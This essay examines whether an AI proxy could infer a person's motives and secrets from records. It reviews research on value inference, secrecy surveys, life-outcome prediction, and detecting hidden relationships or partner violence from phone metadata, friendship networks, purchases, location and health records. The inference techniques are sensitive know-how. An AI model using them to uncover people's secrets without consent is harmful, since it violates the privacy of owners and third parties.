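For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. The banker who resigned may care about borrowers and have acted sensibly, but her behaviour fits equally well with wanting to be as rich as possible and being completely unable to pursue that goal.

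Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example in which Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he does. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with a different way of judging Bob's cards.

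Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an explanation. Starting from a sensible account of someone's goals and reasoning, one can reverse all the goals and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a woman who wants to protect borrowers from one who wants to ruin them but always acts against that goal.

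They also argue that the sensible account is more complex than some absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person in each situation. They offer this as a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments, and the sensible account may turn out to be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. The point about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Collecting more behaviour would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. That observer could also predict every answer the person would give to a survey, so their result is no obstacle to a proxy that only has to predict what its owner would say today.

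A missing motive is more of an obstacle to a proxy for considered opinions, though how much depends on how "considered" is defined. Rawls's definition excludes distorted judgments, so the proxy has to separate its owner's values from the errors in her thinking, which it can't do from behaviour alone. Fishkin's definition is what someone says after deliberating. That is also behaviour, so an all-knowing observer could predict it, but someone still has to decide which deliberations are fair. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person's behaviour includes what they do when manipulated, and that nothing in the behaviour shows whether the manipulation revealed their goals or overrode them.

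### How far ordinary assumptions help

People often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these assumptions, with enough data, would be enough to infer the rest. Almost any such assumption rules out the explanation that the banker wants to ruin borrowers and always fails.

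Language models have probably learned many of these assumptions from novels, advice columns and court judgments, which are full of people explaining other people's conduct. This doesn't refute the theorem, because a designer who lets a model attribute motives as human writers do is still assuming, reasonably, that those writers are usually right.

A person's written reasons narrow down the possible motives further. In her resignation letter, the teacher may mention only wanting a new challenge, while in an email to her sister she writes that she could no longer bear to sell people loans they couldn't afford. The email is also behaviour, and she might have written it to look principled, but most readers would believe it because people tend to be franker with a sister than with an employer.

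In the original example, suppose that 60% of the moral objectors wrote such an email, as did 5% of the others, perhaps because they wanted to give a nobler reason than boredom. Suppose also that, among people with the same motive, opinions are distributed the same way whether or not they wrote one. Someone with such an email then has a 75% chance of being a moral objector and a 76% chance of favouring regulation, so the proxy changes its guess to "for". Its overall accuracy rises from 54% to 62%, half of what it would gain by knowing every motive. Among the moral objectors, accuracy rises from 10% to 58%.

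The proxy improves only for the objectors who wrote something down. It is still wrong nine times in ten about the 40% who didn't, and is now slightly more confident, because the lack of an email lowers its estimate of their support from 46% to 40%. Emails are therefore a good answer to the claim that motives are unknowable, but they do little to help the proxy model an owner who kept her reasons to herself, and would do equally little for someone who kept a relationship secret.

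A sincere explanation may also be mistaken, as with the Swedish voters who argued for answers they had never given. Such a mistake is less of a problem for predicting a person's current opinion than for predicting their considered one. A woman who wrongly believes she left her job on principle, when she really left because of a bad manager, may still support stricter regulation because of that belief. But her support may be less likely to last through a weekend of argument than that of someone who did give up a salary on principle.

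Researchers have made some progress by stating their assumptions precisely. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied people who are still learning how to get what they want, as the teacher perhaps was when she joined the bank at 22. They proved that some methods can recover such a person's goals if her choices improve over time in specified ways, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition under which an observer can recover someone's rewards exactly. The observer must already know a way of behaving that would bring the person an expected reward of zero in every situation, which means knowing something about the person's rewards before trying to infer them.

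Knowing the goal still isn't enough to predict every choice. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied AI agents that competently pursue a goal an observer can measure. They found that the observer can only partly predict from past behaviour what such an agent will do in a new situation, because past behaviour doesn't fully reveal what the agent believes about cause and effect.

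In their example, a medical AI chooses between a new treatment and an old one for patients whose attitudes to health it cannot observe. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen. Doctors then give every patient a second drug that improves blood pressure. Under one set of beliefs, the new treatment succeeds for 80% of patients and the old one for 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. An observer who has watched the AI at work can't tell which treatment it will now prefer.

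A fair briefing on bank regulation could be a similarly new situation for the teacher. Her records may show that she wants to protect borrowers, but not whether she thinks stricter rules would protect them or stop banks from lending to them. People are also less consistent than the agents in this theory, so the uncertainty is probably greater. But Bellot and colleagues found that an observer can generally rule out more choices when the new circumstances were already common in the data. So a proxy should do better when its owner's records include many occasions when she read up on a question before making up her mind.

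## What surveys and linked records show to be missing from the data

The percentages in the banker example were hypothetical. Researchers have studied how often real records lack such facts by asking people about their secrets and motives and, in some studies, comparing the answers with official records.

### Why a fact may be missing

A fact can be missing from a woman's records for at least five reasons.

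| Cause | Example | Who or what may still hold the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | A conversation on a walk changed her mind about prisons | Her memory and her companion's |
| She concealed it | She paid off a relative's gambling debts in cash | Her memory and the relative's |
| It is older than the records | Her father lost his job in a strike when she was ten | Family memory, perhaps a local newspaper |
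| It is in someone else's data | Her brother described her breakdown in an email to his wife | The brother's account |
| The records contain the event but not the reason | She resigned from a bank | Her memory and anyone she told |

What would help depends on why the information is missing. Connecting more of her accounts can't recover a conversation that nobody wrote down. Asking her might, but it probably wouldn't reveal the debts. Using her brother's email would require his permission.

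Records usually don't show why someone changed careers. Employers, tax offices and banks all record the job change, but they don't need to know the reason for it.

A secret relationship that shaped someone can be missing from the data both because they hid it and because it happened before the records begin. A woman of 60 who hid a relationship at 20 did so in 1986, 18 years before Gmail existed. Official records can also start late. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), which introduced the life2vec model, used Danish registers from 2008 to 2015. But the woman's former partner may have letters or diaries that describe the relationship.

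### Reasons for leaving a job

Economists who study layoffs often have employment records that don't give the reason a job ended. They usually assume that a worker lost the job involuntarily if the employer's workforce shrank by 30% or more around that time. Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin (2019), in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, compared this rule with workers' own explanations. They linked American unemployment insurance records to a survey in which workers chose from 14 possible reasons for a job ending. The data covered about 6,500 departures between 2000 and 2006, all from jobs that had lasted at least a year. Interviewers asked about the previous four months, so people had little time to forget.

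The rule identified only 28% of the workers who said they had left because of "distress" at the firm, meaning a layoff, a bankruptcy, a sale of the business or a lack of work. Of the departures it labelled involuntary, 45% were by workers who gave some other reason, and nearly a fifth were by workers who said they had quit for another job.

Out of 1,000 departures, about 200 workers blamed distress. The rule identified 56 of them and wrongly included about 45 others, so it matched the workers' answers in roughly 811 cases. Assuming that nobody left because of distress would match them in 800. The employment records were therefore barely better than no records for identifying individual workers' stated reasons.

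That is a harsh test of a rule that economists designed to study average earnings, using only one fact about the employer. Other records would help, such as bank records, where a proxy with access could see unemployment benefit payments. In the same survey, 66% of people who said they had received unemployment benefit blamed distress, compared with 11% of those who had not.

Earnings after a departure are another clue to why someone left. Among people who left shrinking firms, those who blamed the firm's distress had large initial earnings losses, while those who said they had quit for another job earned slightly more than similar workers who stayed at stable firms. This suggests that the stated reasons were not just noise. But the clue would mislead a proxy about the banker who became a teacher, because her salary fell and she would look more like someone who had lost her job than someone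 who had quit.

It is also much easier to tell a layoff from a resignation than to tell why someone resigned. Even the survey would probably have missed the teacher's motive. The most common answer, from 32% of people, was that they had quit to take another job, and she could truthfully have given it too. Another 14% had "quit for some other reason". To record moral objections, a proxy would have to let its owner answer in her own words.

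### How much people keep secret

Slepian, Chun and Mason (2017), in *The Experience of Secrecy*, studied concealment mostly through anonymous online surveys, because people may be reluctant to reveal secrets in a laboratory. They asked 2,000 people to describe a secret they were keeping, and drew up a list of 38 common kinds from the replies, including theft, abortion, a hidden relationship, discontent at work, and a belief or ideology. They then asked three new groups of 200 people whether they had experienced each one and whether they had kept it from some people or from everyone.

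In each group, at least 96% were keeping a secret. The average participant was keeping about 13 of the 38 kinds of secret from at least one person and had told nobody about five or six of those, though the numbers varied widely. The researchers also gave the questionnaire to 200 people picnicking in New York's Central Park, who again averaged about 13 but had kept only three from everyone. The picnickers may have confided in more people, or they may have been less frank in person.

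The secrets people most often kept from everyone were thoughts about someone outside their relationship, sexual behaviour, lies and romantic desires. Most have no obvious bearing on policy, though some could affect a person's views on divorce or sexual morality.

Among people who had had the relevant experience, discontent at work was one of the three kinds of secret they were least likely to keep entirely to themselves, followed by a belief or ideology. A hidden relationship ranked near the middle. If the banker hid her disgust with banking from her boss, she had quite likely told someone else.

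The survey measured what people kept from each other, not what is missing from their records. A man who hides an affair from his wife may have sent his lover hundreds of messages, and a woman may have told all her friends about an abortion without ever writing about it. So neither 13 nor five is an estimate of how many facts would be hidden from a proxy. The list also includes trivial secrets, such as planning a surprise for someone.

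A secret may also produce little behaviour for a proxy to observe. Slepian and colleagues estimated that people actively hid a typical secret in conversation only about twice a month, but found themselves thinking about it four or five times a month when away from the people they were hiding it from. Such thoughts might gradually change someone's opinion of marriage law, for example, without leaving any record.

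Later publications have mostly repeated these counts. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) cited the 2017 paper for the finding that 97% of people have a secret, and *The psychology of secrets* (Young, 2024) cited it for the averages of 13 and five. *Secrecy in Everyday Life* (Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues, 2024) noted that most research on secrecy asks people to look back over long periods, and reported two studies that followed people's daily lives more closely.

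The list of 38 left out the secrets that people keep for others. In *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, Slepian and Greenaway (2018) studied more than 600 people who held more than 10,000 secrets. Some of what is missing from one person's data may therefore be in a friend's messages. A proxy could read those messages only with the friend's consent, and giving it might betray a confidence.

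### What thousands of variables left out

A broader way to look for missing facts is to collect as much data as possible about people, try to predict what happens to them, and then interview them about what the data missed. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), did the prediction step in 2017. It gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had collected the data over the child's first nine years by questioning parents, teachers and eventually the children, visiting their homes and testing the children's development.

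The researchers formed 160 teams and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the household's material hardship and whether the main caregiver had been laid off. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers tested the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average).

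A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means they were perfect. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child (√0.81 = 0.9).

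A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth and tended to be wrong for the same families. This suggests that the data, rather than any one team's method, limited the predictions.

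Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, then interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, so could not steer the family towards an explanation.

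They divided the prediction error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error comes from differences between people whose data are identical, like the bankers who resigned for different reasons. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for such people, and it is the only part of the error that a better model can reduce.

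The interviews revealed several kinds of facts missing from the data. Lola (a pseudonym) had a grade average of 3.75 out of 4, while the algorithm had predicted 3.04. When she was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Her grandparents let the family use their address so that she could attend a better school. The survey had not measured this support.

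Hennessey's predicted average was 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25. At nine, she said in a survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The data included the relationship but didn't distinguish it from many milder ones.

In other cases, the important event came after the data ended. Bella's father died and her mother became depressed. Charles, who attended an online school, spent the term the survey asked about in the basement playing video games. A proxy with up-to-date records would not have this problem when predicting its owner's current opinions, but it would when predicting them several years ahead. Facts like Lola's and Hennessey's could be missing even from up-to-date records.

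Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A wealthy family from another state had mentored one child, and another child's landlord had built him a gym in the basement. These facts mattered to one person each, and no questionnaire could ask about everything like them. An open-ended conversation would be more likely to uncover them.

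An algorithm given more facts also needs more cases, or more outside knowledge, to learn what each fact implies. A language model may have an advantage here because it was trained on many accounts of events such as a neighbour helping or a mother failing to help. It might therefore be able to judge the importance of a fact that appears only once in the data.

The interviews are better evidence of which facts were missing than of how much each one mattered. The families already knew how the children's grades had turned out, and may have remembered events that fitted. Other children with equally helpful neighbours may have got poor grades. Opinions may also be easier to predict than grades six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the time gap is very short or when an earlier measure of the same outcome predicts it well, as past party loyalty often does in politics.

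### What larger datasets have added

Since the Challenge, researchers have tried larger populations, newer models and many more outcomes. Life2vec treated each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that its training data covered six million Danes, and that the sequences helped predict mortality and other outcomes.

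LifeSentence is a language model trained on survey data that followed people over time. It generates life histories that reproduce familiar patterns, such as the pay gap between men and women and the fall in mothers' earnings after they have children. A model can reproduce these group patterns without any information about why a particular woman left her job.

A Dutch competition, reported in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), compared official registers with a survey. Researchers were asked to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The register models could learn from about four million people, with records going back to 1995. The survey covered only 1,382 people, but it asked about things like their health, values, relationships and plans for children.

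The competition scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect score is 1, but the researchers simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy and estimated that the highest achievable score is lower.

| Predictor | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, education, partner and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
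| Stated plans to have children | not available | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because more people in the survey had a child (22%, compared with 15% in the registers). But Sivak and colleagues also tested the best model of each type on the same people, and the survey model made smaller errors. Two newer methods, a version of life2vec and a language model, were both adapted to the register data and each scored 0.57, slightly below the best conventional model.

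The registers lacked people's plans, which people could easily report in a survey. These plans were useful, and only 38% of the survey models did better than a model that used nothing else. When the researchers removed the plans from two of the strongest models, performance dropped substantially, so the other answers could not make up for them.

This is encouraging for a proxy that asks its owner questions, but less so for one that only reads official records. It doesn't show how well a proxy could do with private records, such as a couple's emails, which might make it obvious that they want a baby. People also usually know they are considering whether to have a child, which is not true of many policy questions.

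*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) applied the original Challenge's procedure to nearly 500 outcomes in education, finances, health and social relationships, to test whether the Challenge's six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. The predictions were generally poor across the larger set too.

### How far people can explain themselves

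Asking people may not supply a motive missing from their records, because they can know what they did and planned without knowing what caused it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

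Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory, as an onlooker would, and are right only when the theory happens to be right. If so, a language model that has learned the same theories might predict an owner's stated reason quite well, even if the owner didn't know the real cause and the model couldn't identify it.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of their own past, feelings and plans. A woman can therefore reliably report that she had a secret relationship, even if she cannot reliably say whether it changed her view of marriage law. An onlooker with a good theory of what changes people's opinions would not know about the relationship.

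Critics thought the argument went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the experimenters could detect an influence by comparing many people, while each participant saw only their own case. They thought psychologists should ask when people can report the causes of their behaviour, rather than whether they can. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are thinking while they do a task. Explanations they give later are less reliable because they may have to reconstruct their reasons.

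Flaaen and colleagues found a similar problem in the employment data. A worker who says she quit for a better job may be telling the truth, but she may have started looking because she expected layoffs. In a typical quarter, about 2.1% of the workers at sharply shrinking firms left and said they had quit for another job. At stable firms, the figure was about 0.7%. If the shrinking firms would otherwise have lost workers at the same rate, the share of these resignations that the contraction caused is

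(2.1 − 0.7) / 2.1 ≈ 67%.

This method, applied to every stated reason, gives an estimate that the contraction caused about 85% of departures from shrinking firms, although only 55% of the workers who left blamed distress. The records were therefore a better guide to the underlying cause at these firms than the workers' answers suggested. But the estimate applies to the group and can't identify which workers would have stayed if their firm hadn't shrunk. A proxy would also need data on which reason its owner believes, because someone who thinks she left for a better job may feel differently about employment law from someone who thinks her employer pushed her out.

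People's explanations of why they left a job seem to become less accurate with time. Flaaen and colleagues compared their 55% with an earlier California study, which used a survey about job losses over the previous three years. In that study, at most 14% of the workers whose departures the records classed as involuntary reported losing a job involuntarily. The studies differed in other respects, but Flaaen and colleagues attributed the gap to faulty memory. An email the banker wrote on the day she resigned may therefore be better evidence of her motive than what she tells her proxy ten years later.

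## Whether secrets can be inferred from emails, purchases, location and health records

A person's records can contain signs of a secret they have kept for years. Researchers have detected romantic partners, illnesses and abuse from data that did not mention them, though nearly always for people who had disclosed the fact elsewhere.

A proxy could learn a secret by retrieving it or by inferring it. It can retrieve a secret that the owner stated somewhere in her records, perhaps in an old email she has forgotten. If none of her records states the secret, the proxy has to infer it. *Artificial intelligence in intimate partner violence risk pathways*, a review published in June 2026, similarly distinguishes programs that make information about abuse easier to find in existing files from programs that predict who is at risk.

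Suppose Helen had a relationship that she told nobody about, and it changed her view of marriage law. To represent her on that subject, a proxy might have to infer that the relationship happened, who it was with, and how it changed her views. Researchers have been most successful at identifying partners and less successful at telling whether someone has a partner at all. Studies of the four kinds of record barely address how a relationship changes someone's opinions.

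### Emails, calls and social networks

Language models can infer a good deal about a person from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each person: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4, the best model, was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 91.5% for relationship status and 62.5% for income.

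Some of the clues were subtle. In one illustration, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn that way. The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and similar details. GPT-4 still identified about 55% of locations, down from 86%, so it was doing more than retrieving facts people had stated.

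The 85.5% means less than it seems to, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true. The researchers inferred what they could from the comments and marked the models against those inferences. Eight facts about each of 520 people would make 4,160, but the researchers were reasonably sure of only 1,066. GPT-4's score therefore covers about a quarter of the facts, the ones a careful human reader could find. A correct guess that someone was married did not count if the researchers had seen no sign of it. None of the eight facts was a motive, and few people would keep any of them closely secret.

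Private emails are probably more revealing than public comments, but they are harder to use in a test. Staab and colleagues note that collections such as the emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company, generally lack verified facts about the people in them. A current model would probably find more than GPT-4 did in 2023, but it could still only interpret what people wrote. If Helen and her partner arranged everything in person, her inbox might contain no clues.

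Phone records can reveal a romantic relationship even without the content of the calls or texts. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) studied volunteers who installed an app that recorded the time, length and phone numbers of their calls and texts. *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) reports that 823 adults took part and that the logs covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. The researchers identified romantic partners with 80% accuracy from calls and 76% from texts, measured against relationship statuses on Facebook.

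It was harder to tell whether a volunteer had a partner at all. *MetaPhone*, a preliminary report by Mutchler and a colleague (2013), described a program that could recognise about six in ten people with partners while mislabelling relatively few single people. Recognising more than eight in ten meant mislabelling one in three single people.

Akpan describes five cases in which the phone logs also suggested more sensitive facts, and says that the researchers confirmed two, a heart-rhythm disorder and the purchase of a rifle. In another case, a volunteer's calls suggested that he or she was starting to grow cannabis, which was plausible but unconfirmed. Even a call to a specialist clinic could be on behalf of a relative. The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), and said that future work could check the inferences against more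 comprehensive evidence than Facebook.

Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, tried to identify partners on Facebook using only the pattern of friendships. They studied about 1.3 million users who had listed a partner. An obvious guess is the friend with whom someone shares the most other friends, but this was right only 24.7% of the time, because people also share many friends with colleagues and classmates. A better clue was a measure they called dispersion:

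dispersion = number of pairs of mutual friends who are not connected to each other

Two mutual friends count as unconnected if they are not friends with each other and, apart from the couple, share no friend in the person's network. Suppose Helen and her husband share 20 friends, ten from her office and ten from his family. If the friends within each group know each other but the two groups have no links, there are 10 × 10 = 100 unconnected pairs, so the dispersion is 100. Helen also shares 20 friends with a colleague, but they all know each other, so the dispersion is 0. A refined version of the measure identified the partner for 50.6% of all users and 60.7% of married ones. Adding data such as messages, photos and profile views raised the overall figure to 70.5%.

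The friendship measure would mostly fail to detect a secret relationship. Couples have high dispersion because they introduce each other to friends, relatives and colleagues, which a secret couple avoids. If Helen and her lover share one friend or none, there are no pairs of mutual friends to count. The measure also worked better on relationships that users had reported long ago, because those couples' friendships had had time to overlap, which a secret couple's might never do.

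Profile views are a more promising clue. Among users who were "in a relationship" rather than engaged or married, the friend whose profile they had viewed most was their partner in 44.1% of cases, while the friend with the highest dispersion was their partner in 34.4%. Profile views were especially useful in the first year of a relationship. They might also reveal a lover Helen kept secret, since she could have looked at his profile every day without introducing him to anyone.

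Backstrom and Kleinberg also tried to predict whether users had a partner at all, with much less success. Always guessing the more common answer was right 59.8% of the time. The friendship network alone raised this to 61.6%, while age, sex, country and time on the site alone raised it to 67.9%. Combining them gave 68.3%, so adding the network improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Purchases

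Card records distinguish people from one another very well. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of purchases by 1.1 million people. The place and time of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them, and knowing a purchase's price increased the risk of identification by 22% on average. According to MIT Media Lab's *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, the data covered 10,000 stores and contained no names or account numbers.

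This finding means that someone who knew a few of Helen's purchases could find the rest in a supposedly anonymous file. Helen gave her proxy the records herself, so it has to interpret them rather than identify her. A hotel bill could be for an affair, a conference or a night of undisturbed sleep. The 90% figure doesn't measure how well anyone could tell these apart.

The best-known story about purchases revealing a secret comes from a 2012 article in The New York Times Magazine. The journalist Charles Duhigg reported that the American retailer Target had used purchases of about 25 products to score shoppers on how likely they were to be pregnant. A company statistician had developed the score by studying women on Target's baby-shower registry, who were not hiding their pregnancies. Duhigg also described a father who complained that Target had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby products,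 and later learned that she was pregnant. The story may well be true, but one correct guess doesn't show how many other shoppers Target wrongly identified as pregnant.

A proxy connected to a bank account may also have less detail than a shop. A card statement usually lists the shop and the total but not the items, though emailed receipts may list some of them. Cash payments appear only as withdrawals. On a joint account, it may be unclear which partner bought something, and someone with a secret has a good reason to avoid that account.

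### Location

A hidden part of someone's romantic life can leave traces in location data. In 2021 The Pillar, an American Catholic news site, reported that a senior priest at the national bishops' conference had used Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and visited gay bars. Its journalists had obtained commercially available data from phone apps. The data contained no names, but the journalists linked one device to the priest, who resigned shortly before they published the story.

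A single success can't show how often such data would reveal a secret, because nobody knows how many people with similar secrets left no usable trace. The data also pointed to an app and some places rather than to a relationship with a particular person, and they couldn't show what the priest believed. Two priests with such a history could leave the same phone records even if one rejected the Church's teaching on sexuality and the other accepted it and felt guilty. A proxy would have to distinguish between them to vote on same-sex marriage on their behalf.

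Location data reveal more about a relationship when they cover both people. *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (Eagle, Pentland and Lazer, 2009) compared phone records with people's own reports of their friendships and of the time they spent near each other. The phone records alone were enough to infer 95% of friendships, because friends had distinctive patterns of when and where they were together. People's reports of proximity differed from the phone records, depending on how recent and memorable the meetings were.

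Helen and her lover might well have shown the same pattern as a pair of friends. But the study checked its inferences against survey answers, so if she had denied knowing him, it would have counted a correct inference as a mistake. The pattern also wouldn't distinguish an affair from a close friendship.

Leaving her own phone at home might not have hidden the meetings. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution*, which describes a large Copenhagen study, points out that data from one participant can reveal where others were and who was with them. A proxy that reads only its owner's records would not have other people's data. Even its access to her own movements may be patchy, as Gemini's is.

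### Health records

Violence by a partner is one secret that doctors and researchers have a practical reason to look for in medical records. In *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of 841 women who had enrolled in a domestic abuse programme at an American hospital, and 5,212 patients of similar age and ethnicity with no diagnosis of abuse. The records included diagnoses, medication, visits, scans and clinical notes. The researchers deleted diagnoses that directly indicated abuse, and the part of each scan report that gave the reason for the scan, so the models had to infer the violence from other signs.

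The best model had an AUC of 0.88 on patients who were not in its training data, which means it would score a randomly chosen abused patient above a randomly chosen patient from the comparison group 88% of the time. To turn scores into yes-or-no predictions, Gu and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the model correctly classified at least 73% of the abused patients and at least 73% of the comparison group.

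The researchers also tested whether the model could recognise abuse before a woman reported it. Among women who joined the programme in 2023, the model flagged 80.6% an average of about 3.7 years in advance. Some of these early flags may have been luck, because the model made a new prediction each day a patient had contact with the hospital, which gave frequent visitors more chances to be flagged. The researchers also labelled every visit by an abused woman as a case of abuse, including visits from before the violence began. The records started only in 2017, so the model could not use earlier signs.

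The model also performed fairly well on other groups. Its AUC was 0.82 for women in a programme at another hospital in the same network, and 0.84 for patients who had a diagnosis of abuse but had not joined a programme. But all these women's abuse had come to a doctor's attention, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that victims who are reluctant to disclose abuse or seek help are underrepresented.

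Partner violence is also easier to detect in medical records than most secrets, because it can cause injuries, pain and distress that bring people to hospital. Helen's relationship might have had no medical consequences. If it led to counselling, the notes might describe it in detail, but the proxy would then be reading about the secret rather than inferring it.

Smaller studies have tested other health-related records. The review *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a study by Zaman and colleagues in which 56 people shared their Google searches. The wording and timing of the searches differed between people who had experienced partner violence and those who had not. This result justifies a larger study, but the sample is too small to show that searches can reliably reveal partner violence.

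Asking people in private can reveal what their records omit. In a randomised trial, Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*, compared clinics' usual spoken questions with a private questionnaire on the examination-room computer. The share of patients screened rose from 45% to 65%, and the share reporting partner violence in the past year rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. The extra screening could explain only a small part of this fifteenfold increase in reports, so most of it presumably came from patients' willingness to answer in private. An owner might likewise tell her proxy a secret if she trusted it not to repeat it.

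### What the records could reveal about Helen's relationship

If the relationship was recent, each kind of record could help with part of the inference.

| Record | That it happened | Who it was with | How it changed her views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and messages | Likely, if the couple wrote to each other | Likely | Only if she discussed the subject |
| Call and message logs | A hint, since close friends also talk often | A good guess, if she had a partner at all | No |
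| Purchases | A weak hint | Rarely | Perhaps a hint from later donations |
| Location | A hint from repeated visits | Sometimes, with the other person's data | Perhaps a hint from attending a protest |
| Health records | Only if it led to treatment or counselling | Only if the notes mention the person | Only if the notes mention her views |

The effect on her views matters most for a vote, and the records reveal the least about it. If her lover was married, discovering the relationship would not show how it changed her views on divorce. She might have concluded that divorce should be easier, so that people don't have to live double lives, or that it should be harder, because she saw what the affair did to his children.

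A designer who wants to predict Helen's current opinion should therefore look first for what she has said about marriage, such as a message to a friend about a divorce in the news. The relationship, like the banker's motive, might matter more for predicting her considered opinion than her current one.

Researchers could test whether such inferences work by surveying people's opinions every year and later asking them in confidence about secret experiences they had between surveys. Asking only afterwards would be less reliable, because people often misjudge what caused their opinions.

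A relationship that ended before the records begin is much harder to infer. If Helen's took place in 1986, only its later effects could appear in her data. She might visit the same town every year, or stay in touch with a man whose connection to her is unclear. Both have ordinary explanations, such as an old college friendship.

Helen's records would not show even the end of the relationship. *The Stability of Transient Relationships* (2022) studied pairs of people whose communication stopped, which may mean that a relationship has paused or ended. Her records would begin too late to capture that silence. Even in recent data, silence would be ambiguous, because couples also stop emailing each other when they switch to another app or move in together.

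### False alarms

Because most people don't have any particular secret, even a good detector will flag many people who don't have it. Suppose 5% of people have a past like Helen's, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 50 have such a past and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. The share of flagged people who really have such a past is

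40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 people correctly, fewer than the 950 that would be correct if it assumed nobody had such a past. Its results are still informative, because a flag raises the probability of such a past from 5% to 30%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1%.

The table shows the results for other error rates if the secret were equally rare. The rates for phone and hospital records come from the studies above, which tested for things other than this secret, so those rows only illustrate the arithmetic.

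| Detector | True cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flagged people who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| A stricter version | 50% | 1% | 72% |
| Mutchler, whether someone has a partner | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| Gu and colleagues, partner violence | 73% | 27% | 12% |

The stricter cut-off makes a flag much more trustworthy, but it misses half the people with the secret. No cut-off removes this trade-off, although better data can reduce it.

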